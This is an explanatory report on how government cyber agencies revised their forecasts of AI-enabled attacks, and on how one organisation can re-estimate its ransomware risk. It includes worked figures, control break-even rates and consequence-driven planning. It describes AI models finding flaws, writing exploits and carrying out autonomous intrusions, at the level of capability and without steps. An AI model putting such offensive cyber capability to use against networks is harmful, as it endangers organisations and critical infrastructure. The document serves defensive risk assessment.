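These grades implied that skilled attackers would remain nearly as scarce as before. AI would help a novice write a convincing email, but would not help them move through the network after someone clicked on it. The NCSC thought that finding flaws, writing exploits and moving between machines would still depend on human experts. It listed expertise, equipment, time, money and good training data as things attackers would need for more advanced uses of AI, and saw a realistic possibility that these would matter less as better models spread. The whole assessment assumed no significant breakthrough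 in AI, and the agency advised readers to keep that assumption under review.

In May 2025 the NCSC again called an increase in threats "almost certain", but its reasons had changed considerably. It now expected the most significant development to be AI that helps attackers find and exploit software flaws. The agency thought skilled attackers who could adapt or build their own models were highly likely to get better at finding flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. It expected most other groups to use models they could buy or download, which spares them from collecting training data. It thought only the most capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced attacks. It also said that "technical surprise is likely".

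The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* extended the forecast to 2028, and the agency's annual review came out the same month. According to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, the agency judges it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028. It considers China the best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and judges it highly likely that China intends to do so.

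Whether a document names countries depends partly on its type. The 2024 and 2025 papers were technical assessments, whereas the government also uses an annual review to tell the public, and the states concerned, whom it holds responsible. But evidence also supports the names. The UK and the EU blamed a unit of Russia's FSB security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which the NCSC says could have cut off power to 500,000 people. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) notes that China, Russia and Iran have repeatedly denied such accusations.

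In its post of 1 December, after AISI reported that two models had solved Zero Energy, the NCSC wrote that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies, the agency thinks a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely out of date. Networks that don't meet Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework, a more demanding UK standard for essential services, are the most exposed. The NCSC thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks, and it warns against treating AISI's result as proof that AI can reliably defeat any hardened organisation.

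"Possible – perhaps likely" is looser than the agency's formal language, because the yardstick defines "likely" as 55% to 75% but gives no range for "possible". "A proportion" could mean 2% of networks or 40%. The judgement also covers only what models could do, not how often anyone will try. An assessor can use it as a reason to reopen an estimate but can't derive a new figure from it.

In the post, the NCSC wants organisations to install updates on internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)". This is stricter than the three days suggested earlier as a sign that an organisation is keeping pace. If a system can't be scanned, updated or monitored, the agency advises planning to replace or remove it, and assuming until then that attackers may already be inside.

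### Comparing judgements that look alike

In 2024 the agency judged more attacks "almost certain", which means a probability of at least 95% on the yardstick. In 2026 it judged an AI-assisted ransomware attack on infrastructure "highly likely", which means between 80% and 90%. The agency had become more worried, but the later probability is lower because it is for a much more specific event.

RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarises a June 2026 speech at the defence think tank by Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive. The agency then thought attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. In November it judged a different event "highly likely", one for which a single ransomware attack would be enough. That event could be more probable even if the agency's view hadn't changed,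 so the two judgements don't show that the probability rose by about 20 percentage points in five months.

A single attack is a low bar. RUSI reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it in the year to May 2026, or about 17 a month. (Computer Weekly's account of the speech fits the same 200 into five months. That seems less plausible, because 40 a month would make 480 a year, and according to Constantin the NCSC gave support in only 337 incidents of all kinds in the year to August.) At 17 a month there would be about 400 incidents in two years. If each had a 0.5% chance of being a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware, the chance of at least one would be

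1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰ = about 87%

The NCSC's judgement is therefore consistent with such attacks making up only one in 200 infrastructure incidents.

The judgement is also consistent with a very small chance for each operator. An 80% to 90% chance of at least one attack in two years corresponds to an average of 0.8 to 1.2 attacks a year across the country, if attacks occur independently. If 1,000 operators (a hypothetical number) were equally exposed, each would have about a 0.1% chance of being attacked in a year. An operator that copied "highly likely" into its own risk register would overstate that chance by a factor of several hundred. Real operators aren't equally exposed, and the judgement covers only one kind of attack, so 0.1% would be a poor estimate of an operator's total risk.

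The yearly probability also depends on whether "by 2028" means the start or the end of that year. Counting from November 2026, the period is either 14 or 26 months. At a steady rate, the same 80% to 90% would give a yearly probability of 75% to 86% over the shorter period and 52% to 65% over the longer one. The Straits Times reports that the NCSC told Britain to prepare for such an attack in the next two years, which is closer to the later date.

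### Which forecasts came true

Enough time has passed to check most of what the NCSC predicted in 2024 and some of what it predicted in 2025.

| Forecast | Term | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks by early 2026 | Almost certain | Attacks increased, but AI's share of the increase is unknown |
| Attackers make more advanced use of AI before 2025 | Unlikely | The best-known public cases date from 2025 or later, as expected |
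| Capable groups sell AI-enabled tools | Almost certain | Sales began, but one early seller had little skill |
| AI shortens the time from disclosure of a flaw to an attack | Almost certain | Correct: attackers can now need only hours |
| AI intrusion tools reach a wider range of attackers by 2027 | Highly likely | Correct |
| Skilled attackers use AI automation to help avoid detection by 2027 | Highly likely | Little public sign so far, and many current tools are noisy |
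| Fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish by 2027 | Unlikely | Arguably happened already |

The NCSC predicted the direction of change well. Its clearest error was about how soon attackers could do without skilled people. It had expected capable groups to build the tools and novices to buy them, but the August 2025 ransomware seller apparently couldn't have written the product without a model. In 2026, attackers reportedly used autonomous tools against Asian government bodies, and the intrusion in Argentina took 90 minutes after very basic instructions. Whether either counts as "advanced" is debatable, since the NCSC didn't define the word.

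One such miss is weak evidence against the forecaster. "Unlikely" means 25% to 35%, so roughly three in ten events with that label should happen. If one forecaster had said 30% and another 70%, the event would favour the second by only 7 to 3. The miss is stronger evidence because AISI also corrected its own forecast in the same direction, shortening its estimated doubling time for AI cyber ability. An assessor using the NCSC's forecasts for 2028 should allow for the events happening early.

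In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC also wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI. Such increases would be weak evidence of AI use, because ransomware as a service had already increased the number of attacks without AI, and another rise could have the same cause.

### Warnings without probabilities

In June 2026 the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, signed a joint statement to business leaders. Two of the agencies, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, are American. The agency heads warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years" and expected frontier models to exceed what the industry then anticipated.

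The statement contains no probability and doesn't identify which assumptions are out of date. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported that the six agencies expected advanced hacking capabilities to be broadly available to the public within the year, but that forecast isn't in the statement. The agencies wrote only that AI would transform attack and defence, and that the timeline was months.

Other official advice from 2026 shows how quickly an assumption can become outdated. In April, NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) distinguished Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which could turn unknown flaws into working exploits by itself, from other frontier models. For the other models, it said, creating a working exploit was "not an automated process". On 1 September, OpenAI announced that its model could also turn unknown flaws into working exploits by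 itself. A risk assessment that relied on the April distinction would have needed correcting before its first yearly review.

Australia's advice changed during the year. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published its first note on frontier models on 9 April, two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and revised it before the end of the month because it better understood what such models could and couldn't do. In July, the agency told government bodies and large companies in *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) that attackers may use AI to write exploits within hours and strike many victims at once. Companies that had relied on attackers choosing only a few targets could no longer do so. By August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was warning that newer models make it easier to find and exploit weaknesses, including for attackers "that previously lacked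 the knowledge or skills".

The August wording comes close to directly rejecting the assumption that attackers are scarce. It also goes well beyond the NCSC's 2024 position, which was that novices would gain most from better phishing. But "easier" could mean 10% more such attackers or ten times as many, which would lead to very different budgets.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore was cautious about the evidence. Its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (15 April 2026) describes models that can "reportedly" cut the time to find flaws and build exploits from months to hours. The advisory came out eight days after Anthropic's announcement, when few outsiders had tested the model. An assessor who cites it now should give the later test results in place of "reportedly".

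Official bodies also differ on whether defenders need the newest models. In 2025 the NCSC thought that keeping pace with frontier AI would almost certainly be critical to resilience over the next decade. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* reports that Australia's Department of Home Affairs expects a "vulnerability storm" but tells government bodies that they don't need the most advanced models to stay protected and should apply the existing security rules properly. The UK's own trials partly support the Australian advice. Many models slightly behind the frontier scanned code about as well as the best ones, so defenders can sometimes keep pace with attackers without using the same models.

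### Risk registers, premiums and company ratings

Some organisations publish their reasoning less openly than the NCSC. Changes in a government's risk register, an insurer's prices or a company's filings can also be a sign that someone has revised the estimated likelihood of an attack. But each can change for other reasons, or stay the same when that likelihood has changed.

The UK's National Risk Register is slow to reflect changes in officials' estimates because its likelihood bands are wide, so an unchanged score is weak evidence that the estimate stayed the same. If officials doubled their estimate of the likelihood of a serious attack within two years from 6% to 12%, the published score would not change, but a rise from 20% to 40% would raise it to the top score. The same bands apply to every kind of attack the register covers, including cyber and biological attacks.

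The NCSC's "highly likely" doesn't translate directly into the register's top likelihood band either. A register entry describes an emergency serious enough for national planning, whereas the first ransomware attack with AI-powered malware might only shut down one small water company's billing system.

An insurer has a strong reason to get the likelihood right, because it pays when the estimate is too low. Its price still mixes likelihood with other things:

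premium = likelihood × average claim ÷ share of premiums set aside for claims

If an insurer charges $50,000 a year for a policy, sets aside 60% of premiums for claims and expects the average claim to be $1 million, the price implies a 3% annual likelihood of a claim. If the price then rises to $60,000, the insurer may have raised that likelihood to 3.6%. The same increase would result if the insurer instead expected claims to average $1.2 million, or reduced the share set aside to 50% to make more profit. Prices can also fall while an insurer expects more attacks, because it may accept a smaller profit to compete for customers. A customer can ask the insurer or broker whether the likelihood, the average claim or the share set aside has changed.

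Insurers often exclude a type of loss because it can cause many claims at once. Suppose two insurers each have 1,000 customers and expect an average of 30 claims a year. One gets about 30 every year. The other gets none in most years, but once a decade a breach at a shared supplier causes 300 claims at once. The average likelihood of a claim is 3% a year for each customer in both cases, but the second insurer could go bankrupt in a bad year. It might stop covering breaches at shared suppliers, such as the KARTE breach in Japan, even if it thought they were no more likely than before.

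Insurers use catastrophe models to estimate such losses. A new version of a model can produce a much higher loss because its designers assumed that more companies share a supplier, even if they didn't change their assumption about how often attackers succeed. Before using a likelihood from a new version, an assessor should check whether the frequency of events changed or only their size.

Financial supervisors more often tell firms what to prepare for than how likely it is. ThreatCluster's *AI's Impact on Cyber Threats and Board-Level Risks in Australia* (2026) reports that two Australian regulators, one for banks and insurers and one for companies and markets, had issued warnings before the directorate's August guidance. A supervisor might require a bank to show that it could restore payments within a day of a successful attack. That requirement would be reasonable whether the likelihood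 of such an attack was 1% or 20% a year, so the bank can't infer a likelihood from it. Likewise, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies are giving advice on preparation when they tell leaders to assume that breaches will occur. A company that recorded a 100% likelihood because of that advice would no longer be estimating its risk.

A company's own statements need similar care. If a company listed on a stock exchange adds AI-assisted attacks to the risks in its annual report, it may have changed its estimate, or its lawyers may have wanted protection in case investors sue after an attack. Surveys in which executives say they are "more concerned" about AI are also weak evidence, because concern can rise with news coverage while every rating in the company's risk register stays the same. Better evidence would be two dated register entries for the same risk, with the likelihood before and after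 and the factor that changed. A move from "low" to "moderate" in January 2027 that cites only the NCSC's December post would show that the company had read the post, but not that anyone had checked the company's exposure to the internet or how fast it installs updates.

AI developers' thresholds, such as OpenAI's and Magic's, concern a model's abilities or the cost of an attack, not how many people will attack or how often. Developers also have to plan for people who want to steal their models, and RAND designed its operational capacity (OC) levels for that purpose. A plan to keep out OC3 attackers is a kind of estimate, since it implies that the developer accepts some risk from OC4 and OC5 attackers. If AI lets a lone professional work at OC3, the developer should expect many more attempts at that level, even if the wording of its plan doesn't change.

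### What might bias each source

| Source | Usual form of a revision | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC | Words tied to probability ranges | Takes the blame for threats it misses, and is building AI defence programmes of its own |
| Five Eyes and other national agencies | Warnings and advice | Want leaders to spend more on security, and don't pay for it |
| AISI | Numbers about models, such as doubling times | Its work matters more if models are dangerous |
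| Insurers | Prices and exclusions | Gain from higher premiums, but lose customers if they overcharge |
| Financial supervisors | Requirements | Take the blame if a bank fails, and don't bear the cost of compliance |
| AI developers | Ratings of their own models | A high rating advertises the model but can delay its release |

The agencies have an incentive to warn too often, because the public remembers an attack that officials failed to predict far longer than a warning that came to nothing. Money is also at stake. Martin reports that the NCSC plans a £70 million centre that will use AI to find weaknesses across the economy, in addition to the £60 million for Cyber Shield. The agencies may still be right, and they see classified evidence that nobody else does, but these incentives make a warning alone weaker evidence.

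Suppose an agency would issue a warning 90% of the time if the rate of attacks were about to double, and 60% of the time if it weren't. An assessor who thought a doubling was 50% likely should raise that estimate only to 60% after hearing the warning. Warnings from five such agencies, acting independently, would raise it to 88%. But the Five Eyes agencies share intelligence and wrote their statement together, so it should count for little more than one warning.

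### The case that the warnings are overdone

Sceptics can draw most of their evidence from the agencies' own material. Constantin reports that most successful attacks in the NCSC's latest review year still relied on known flaws, stolen passwords and deception. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways. Horne said that AI had not created new ways to attack. When he warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws software makers were fixing. "Real prospect" is also not a term on the yardstick, so nobody will be able to tell later whether the warning was well judged.

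The alarm also looks exaggerated because the advice has hardly changed. CyberScoop observed that the Five Eyes agencies cited no classified evidence and that their recommendations were largely the same as they had been for decades. A sceptic might ask what purpose the revised estimates serve if they lead only to precautions that companies should have taken anyway.

Officials can also mistake an old capability for a new one. CyberScoop reported in June that the Trump administration had placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 after reading a threat report from Amazon, even though older models, including open Chinese ones, could already do what Amazon described. An assessor who raised the estimated likelihood of attack because of Fable 5 would have been responding to an existing danger.

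The objections about method are weaker than they look. If attackers use the same four ways in but try them five times as often, incident records will show the same methods despite the higher attempt rate. Advice can also stay the same while the value of following it rises. A lock that was worth $30,000 a year when burglars were rare may be worth $100,000 when they are common, so a company that reasonably declined to buy it in 2024 might now be making a mistake. The Fable 5 case counts against the sceptics in one respect, because it means attackers could get the capability from models that no export control would reach.

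The sceptics have a stronger case about how much estimates should change. The agencies' publications support revisiting an old estimate, and the NCSC's record suggests that automation may arrive sooner than it forecasts, but neither justifies a particular multiplier for any one organisation. A company that doubles its likelihood estimate and cites only an agency's warning has chosen the number itself. A reviewer should ask what evidence on attempts and defences supports doubling the estimate rather than raising it by 20% or multiplying it by five.

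## Re-estimating likelihood for one organisation, step by step

This example uses a fictional manufacturer of metal parts with 400 employees. All its numbers are also fictional, so only the method applies to other organisations. The company's risk register contains an estimate from early 2025 of the likelihood that criminals will break into the network, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. The security manager now has to revise that estimate for 2027.

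The manager starts by writing down what the estimate counts. An attempt begins when an attacker picks this company and starts trying to get in, and it succeeds if production stops. The old and new estimates have to use the same definitions, or part of the difference between them will come from the wording.

| Input | Early 2025 | First revision | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and willing actors | 50 | 150 | AI does work that used to need a specialist |
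| Attempts per actor per year | 20 | 80 | Each attempt takes less human time |
| Similar targets | 20,000 | 20,000 | None yet |
| Success probability | 10% | 15% | Attackers who get in reach their goal more often |
| Successful attacks a year | 0.005 | 0.09 | |
| Chance of at least one in the year | 0.5% | 8.6% | |

The old 10% success probability came from multiplying a 40% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of reaching the goal once inside and a 50% chance that nobody stops the attack in time. The manager raises only the second figure, to 75%, because AISI's Zero Energy results are mostly evidence about that stage, and the success probability rises to 15%. Most of the 18-fold increase in the rate comes from the other inputs. Revising only the success probability would have raised the estimate from 0.5% to less than 0.8%.

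The manager can check an 18-fold increase against records. Suppose the company belongs to a trade association with 200 similar members, which recorded five successful attacks among them in the past year. The old rate implies one a year, and the new rate implies 18. Five is too many to fit the old estimate. It is also far too few to fit the new one, unless attacks are about to become much more frequent.

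### When cheaper attacks reach more targets

The first revision assumed that criminals would make 12 times as many attempts against the same 20,000 companies. But when attacks get cheaper, smaller victims become profitable too. If the pool of targets grows to 60,000, the manufacturer faces 0.2 attempts a year instead of 0.6. Its rate falls to 0.03 successful attacks a year, or a 3.0% chance of at least one. At that rate, the association's 200 members would suffer about six a year, which is close to the record.

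This fall depends on two assumptions. One is that something other than the number of targets limits the attackers, such as the time it takes to negotiate ransoms. If they could make three times as many attempts when the pool tripled, the rate would go back to 0.09. The other is that they spread their attempts evenly. If they were twice as likely to choose one of the original 20,000 companies as one of the newcomers, the manufacturer's rate would be 0.045, which is a likelihood of 4.4%.

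Better defences would lower the rate further. If round-the-clock monitoring halved the chance that nobody stops the attack, the success probability would fall to 7.5%. The likelihood would then be 4.4% with the original pool and 1.5% with the wider one, which is still three times the old estimate.

The wider pool has the opposite effect on a 15-person workshop that supplies the manufacturer. In 2025 it wasn't worth a skilled criminal's time, so its rate for this kind of attack was effectively zero. It now faces 0.2 attempts a year, like everyone else in the pool. With weaker defences and a 30% success probability, it can expect 0.06 successful attacks a year, twice the manufacturer's rate, which gives a 5.8% chance of at least one.

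The workshop's old estimate was zero, so scaling it up can't produce this figure. The SaferAI study treats choosing realistic numbers for a new type of attack as a separate problem from estimating how much an existing type will grow. The workshop could start with the attempt rate for slightly larger companies that criminals already attack, then use its own figure for the chance that an attempt on the workshop would succeed.

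The workshop's likelihood of suffering a successful attack also matters to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer has 50 suppliers like this one, about three of them will suffer a successful attack each year. If one in 50 of those attacks leaves it without parts it needs, supplier attacks will stop its production about 0.06 times a year, twice as often as attacks on its own network.

### Low, central and high cases

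A single figure of 3.0% would hide how uncertain the inputs are, so the manager prepares three cases.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and willing actors | 75 | 150 | 250 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 40 | 80 | 200 |
| Similar targets | 20,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Success probability | 7.5% | 15% | 30% |
| Successful attacks a year | 0.011 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Chance of at least one in the year | 1.1% | 3.0% | 22% |

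In the low case, attacks don't become cheap enough for attackers to target smaller victims, and faster updates halve the attackers' chance of getting in. This case is worth keeping because, as Martin reported in early November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the discovery of flaws. In the high case, there are more attackers, each attacks much more often, and the company's defences turn out to be weaker than the manager thought. The high rate is 22 times the low one, but even the low one is more than twice the old estimate, so the company can discard the old figure without knowing which case is right.

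To find which input matters most, the manager changes one at a time and keeps the others at their central values:

| Input changed | Range tried | Chance of at least one successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Similar targets | 120,000 to 20,000 | 1.5% to 8.6% |
| Attempts per actor | 40 to 200 | 1.5% to 7.2% |
| Success probability | 7.5% to 30% | 1.5% to 5.8% |
| Capable and willing actors | 75 to 250 | 1.5% to 4.9% |

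In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis to find the input whose uncertainty most raises the top of the range. Here that input is the number of similar targets, which is also one of the easier inputs to investigate. The manager can ask the insurer, the police or the trade association how large recent victims were. If companies with 20 employees now appear regularly among them, the pool of targets has probably widened. Finding out how many people are willing to attack would be much harder and would narrow the range less.

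### Errors that a reviewer can spot

| Error | Effect on the manufacturer's estimate | Sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting one uplift in two factors | If all the evidence came from one fourfold rise in attempts, the central figure should be 1.0%, not 3.0% | The same source appears beside two inputs |
| Using a test score as the success probability | A score of 12 out of 12 gives 18% | The figure is close to 100%, and nothing explains how attackers get in or get past the defenders |
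| Multiplying factors that move together as if they were separate | Combining every extreme value gives anything from 0.2% to 53% | Nobody can describe a year in which all the extreme values would occur |
| Using a matrix with an open-ended top band | A tenfold rise leaves the score unchanged | The inputs changed but the rating didn't |
| Rating everything critical | None, but the estimate no longer affects any decision | Most rows have the top rating, and the order of work is the same as before |

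Double counting is easy to miss because each entry looks reasonable by itself. Cheaper attacks could attract new criminals and lead existing ones to attack more often, but a report that attacks have quadrupled already includes both effects. Murray and colleagues avoid a similar mistake when estimating the probability of success by leaving out any step that would fail for the same reasons as an earlier one. The opposite mistake is to leave out an uplift. If an assessor has already put the probability of success at one step at 100%, AI can't raise it, so the method in the SaferAI study requires any help AI gives with that step to be counted in another.

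Ignoring how factors move together can make a range too wide or too narrow. Cheaper attacks raise the number of attempts but also widen the pool of targets, and these effects partly cancel out. An estimate that combines the most attempts with the smallest pool is therefore too high. The number of actors and the success probability rise together, because more criminals will try an attack that works more often. A high case that raises only one of them is probably too low. The manager therefore built each case around one account of what might happen, instead of collecting all the worst values.

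Suppose the top band of the company's risk matrix is "above 5% a year". If the rate of successful invoice fraud rises from 0.1 to 1 a year, the chance of at least one in a year rises from 9.5% to 63%, but the risk scores 5 out of 5 both times. Cox called this "range compression" in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs of risks, for example less than 10%. Cox advised only using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them, but Talbot points out that many readers took the paper as a condemnation of matrices.

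Levine (2012) proposed a logarithmic scale, with each band covering likelihoods several times those of the band below. This separates very different risks better, but it doesn't help if the top band has no upper limit, as in the UK's National Risk Register. A simpler remedy is to write the yearly rate next to the score. The rate is better than the probability because a rise from 3 successful attacks a year to 30 increases the probability of at least one only from 95% to almost 100%.

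An organisation can also test whether its reviewer would notice an error. Murray and colleagues sent a cyber security expert 12 probabilities with reasons for each, after secretly changing three of the probabilities and their reasons. The expert objected to all three. One expert's result is very little evidence about reviewers in general, but an organisation can repeat the test on its own reviewer in an afternoon.

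### Which accepted risks to reopen

KBY Technologies reports that, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC said organisations may need to review any risk they had previously accepted as manageable. A company with dozens of accepted risks needs an order for doing this. The manager can calculate the rate of successful attacks at which each control starts to pay for itself:

break-even rate = yearly cost of the control ÷ (loss per successful attack × share of that loss the control prevents)

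Suppose a successful attack costs the manufacturer $3 million. Each row below is calculated as if the company buys only that control, because two controls that stop the same attacks are worth less together than the sum of their separate values.

| Accepted risk | Control and yearly cost | Share of loss prevented | Break-even rate | Worth buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders could encrypt the backups too | Tested offline backups, $5,000 | 40% | 0.004 | In every case, and at the old rate |
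| An old remote-access server faces the internet | Replacement, $12,000 | 20% | 0.02 | In the central and high cases |
| Nobody watches the network at night | Round-the-clock monitoring, $90,000 | 50% | 0.06 | In the high case only |
| Offices and factory share one network | Separate networks, $600,000 | 50% | 0.4 | In none of the cases |

The company should reopen the decision about the server first. The server's break-even rate lies between the old estimate of 0.005 and the new central estimate of 0.03, so accepting the risk was right in 2025 and is probably wrong now. The shared network can stay on the list of accepted risks, at least for ransomware, and the backups were worth buying even at the old estimate.

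This order matches the NCSC's priorities, which put systems connected to the internet first, then old systems, then the rest of the network. For the first group, the agency asks whether an organisation knows which systems it exposes, maintains them fast enough, can spot suspicious activity and can isolate and recover them. KBY Technologies suggests listing every service that outsiders can reach, naming an owner for each and marking those that staff can't update within a day. The manager could then compare that list with the accepted risks to see where to start.

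Monitoring is a harder decision. It would save $45,000 a year in the central case, half of what it costs, but $375,000 in the high case. If those were the only two possibilities, it would be worth buying as long as the high case had more than about a 14% chance. The manager only needs to judge whether the high case is more likely than that, which is often easier than estimating a poorly known probability.

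The value of monitoring also depends on how fast the defenders act. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy, while its successor took 15.4 hours. A service that removes intruders within 24 hours would typically have been in time to stop the older model but not the newer one. Before relying on the 50% in the table, the manager should ask the supplier for its response times at night and at weekends.

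Some controls are worth having at almost any likelihood of attack, because they take little money or effort or also protect against other dangers. Offline backups help after a fire or a failed update as well as after an attack. Disconnecting a system that nobody needs to reach from outside may take only an hour. The NCSC also recommends passkeys (a replacement for passwords), practising the response to an incident and removing software that its maker no longer supports. The manager can approve these controls without waiting for a better estimate.

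### Planning from consequences

The manufacturer also has a furnace for hardening metal. If an attacker overrode its temperature limits, a fire could kill workers and destroy the factory, at a cost of $80 million. The manager has no useful record of such attacks on similar companies and can't tell whether the rate is one in 1,000 years or one in 100,000. The expected loss is $80,000 a year at the higher rate and $800 at the lower one. A control that costs $2,000 a year would be an excellent purchase at the higher rate and a poor one at the lower, and more work on the estimate is unlikely to show which rate is right.

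Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed a method for such cases, set out in its *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021). The method assumes that a skilled and determined attacker who targets a critical system will get in. The organisation works backwards from the harm. It identifies the events with the greatest impact, the devices that make them possible and the plausible ways an attacker could reach those devices. It then adds protections and "tripwires" that warn of an approaching attacker.

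For the furnace, the event is the fire and the device is the temperature controller. The protection could be a separate thermostat, not connected to any network, that cuts the power above a fixed temperature. The tripwire could be an alarm that sounds whenever anyone changes the temperature limit outside planned maintenance. In Industrial Cyber's *CIE and CCE methodologies can deliver engineered industrial systems*, two of the laboratory's executives describe similar analogue or manual controls that physically interrupt a sabotaged process. The thermostat works equally well against an amateur, a state or an AI model, and it also protects against a faulty controller.

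*Restoring Trust*, a book chapter on the method, goes further and quotes two of the laboratory's researchers, who call it "reckless" to presume that historical assumptions and approaches can cover cyber threats. This is a good argument about the furnace, since an attacker can deliberately cause a combination of failures that would almost never happen by accident. It is less convincing for ordinary ransomware, where a company has some records and has to choose among many moderate risks. Assuming that every attacker gets in would make all of those risks look urgent. The laboratory's assumption also applies only once an attacker has targeted the system, so it does not address how often that happens.

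The method is also "a considerable undertaking", according to the laboratory's *CCE Phase 1 4 Reference Document* (2023). A mid-sized company could apply it to two or three events and use estimates for the rest. Peterson (2021), in *Consequence and INL's CCE*, takes a position between the two approaches. He thinks that once a company has some basic security controls, the next step should often be to reduce the consequences of an attack, but his general rule is to ask where the next dollar or hour will reduce risk most.

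The manager should therefore stop refining the estimate and plan from the consequences if the attack could kill people or close the company, or if the low and high cases lead to different decisions and no affordable research would narrow the gap. Murray and colleagues also advise modelling extreme losses separately, because their method probably underestimates them.

### When the estimate expires

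The new estimate covers all of 2027, but the manager sets it to expire on 31 March. The estimate assumes that no open-weight model can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy. At the shortest lag AISI measured, that could stop being true as early as March. An early date is safer than one based on Barry's longer lag, because even the people who build the tests can misjudge the pace. According to Constantin, AISI's chief executive wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

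The manager could instead include the expected open-weight model in the estimate now. Suppose it has a 65% chance of arriving, would arrive in the middle of the year and would double the rate of successful attacks from then on. The central estimate for 2027 would rise from 0.03 to about 0.04 successful attacks, which changes none of the decisions in the table. But if the model arrived, the rate would be 0.06 a year, and monitoring would break even in the central case. The manager can therefore reasonably leave the model out for now and revise the estimate when it appears.

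Accepted risks that depend on the estimate should expire on the same day. Whoever accepted them then has to renew the decision or pay for a control. Some events should force an earlier review:

| Event | Input to revisit |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model solves Zero Energy, or finishes The Last Ones in at least 6 of 10 attempts | Actors and attempts |
| A developer gives the public access to cyber abilities that it had restricted | Actors |
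| The trade association's 200 members suffer five or more successful attacks in a quarter | All inputs, probably upwards |
| They suffer one or none in a year | All inputs, probably downwards |
| An urgent update to a system facing the internet takes more than a week | Success probability |
| The company connects a new system to the internet or changes its monitoring service | Success probability |

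A trigger has to be a specific event that hasn't already happened. "An open-weight model finishes The Last Ones" would be useless, because Kimi K3 did so once in ten attempts in the summer. A better trigger would be finishing it in six of ten attempts, which would match the newer version of Mythos Preview. The company also depends on someone running the test and publishing the result, which may take weeks or never happen, so the expiry date serves as a backstop.

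The thresholds for the trade association come from the estimate. At the central rate, its members would suffer an average of 1.5 successful attacks a quarter, and five or more would occur by chance in about 2% of quarters. At the high rate, five or more would occur in over 99% of quarters. At the first revision's rate of 0.09, five or more would occur in slightly less than half of quarters, so a quarter with fewer than five doesn't rule that rate out. Several attacks through one shared supplier should count as one.

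The trigger for lowering the estimate matters as much as the trigger for raising it. At the central rate, the chance of one or no successful attacks in a year among the 200 members is less than 2%, compared with about a third at the low rate. If a year has that few successful attacks, the manager should lower the estimate and check whether any control bought because of the earlier estimate still pays for itself.
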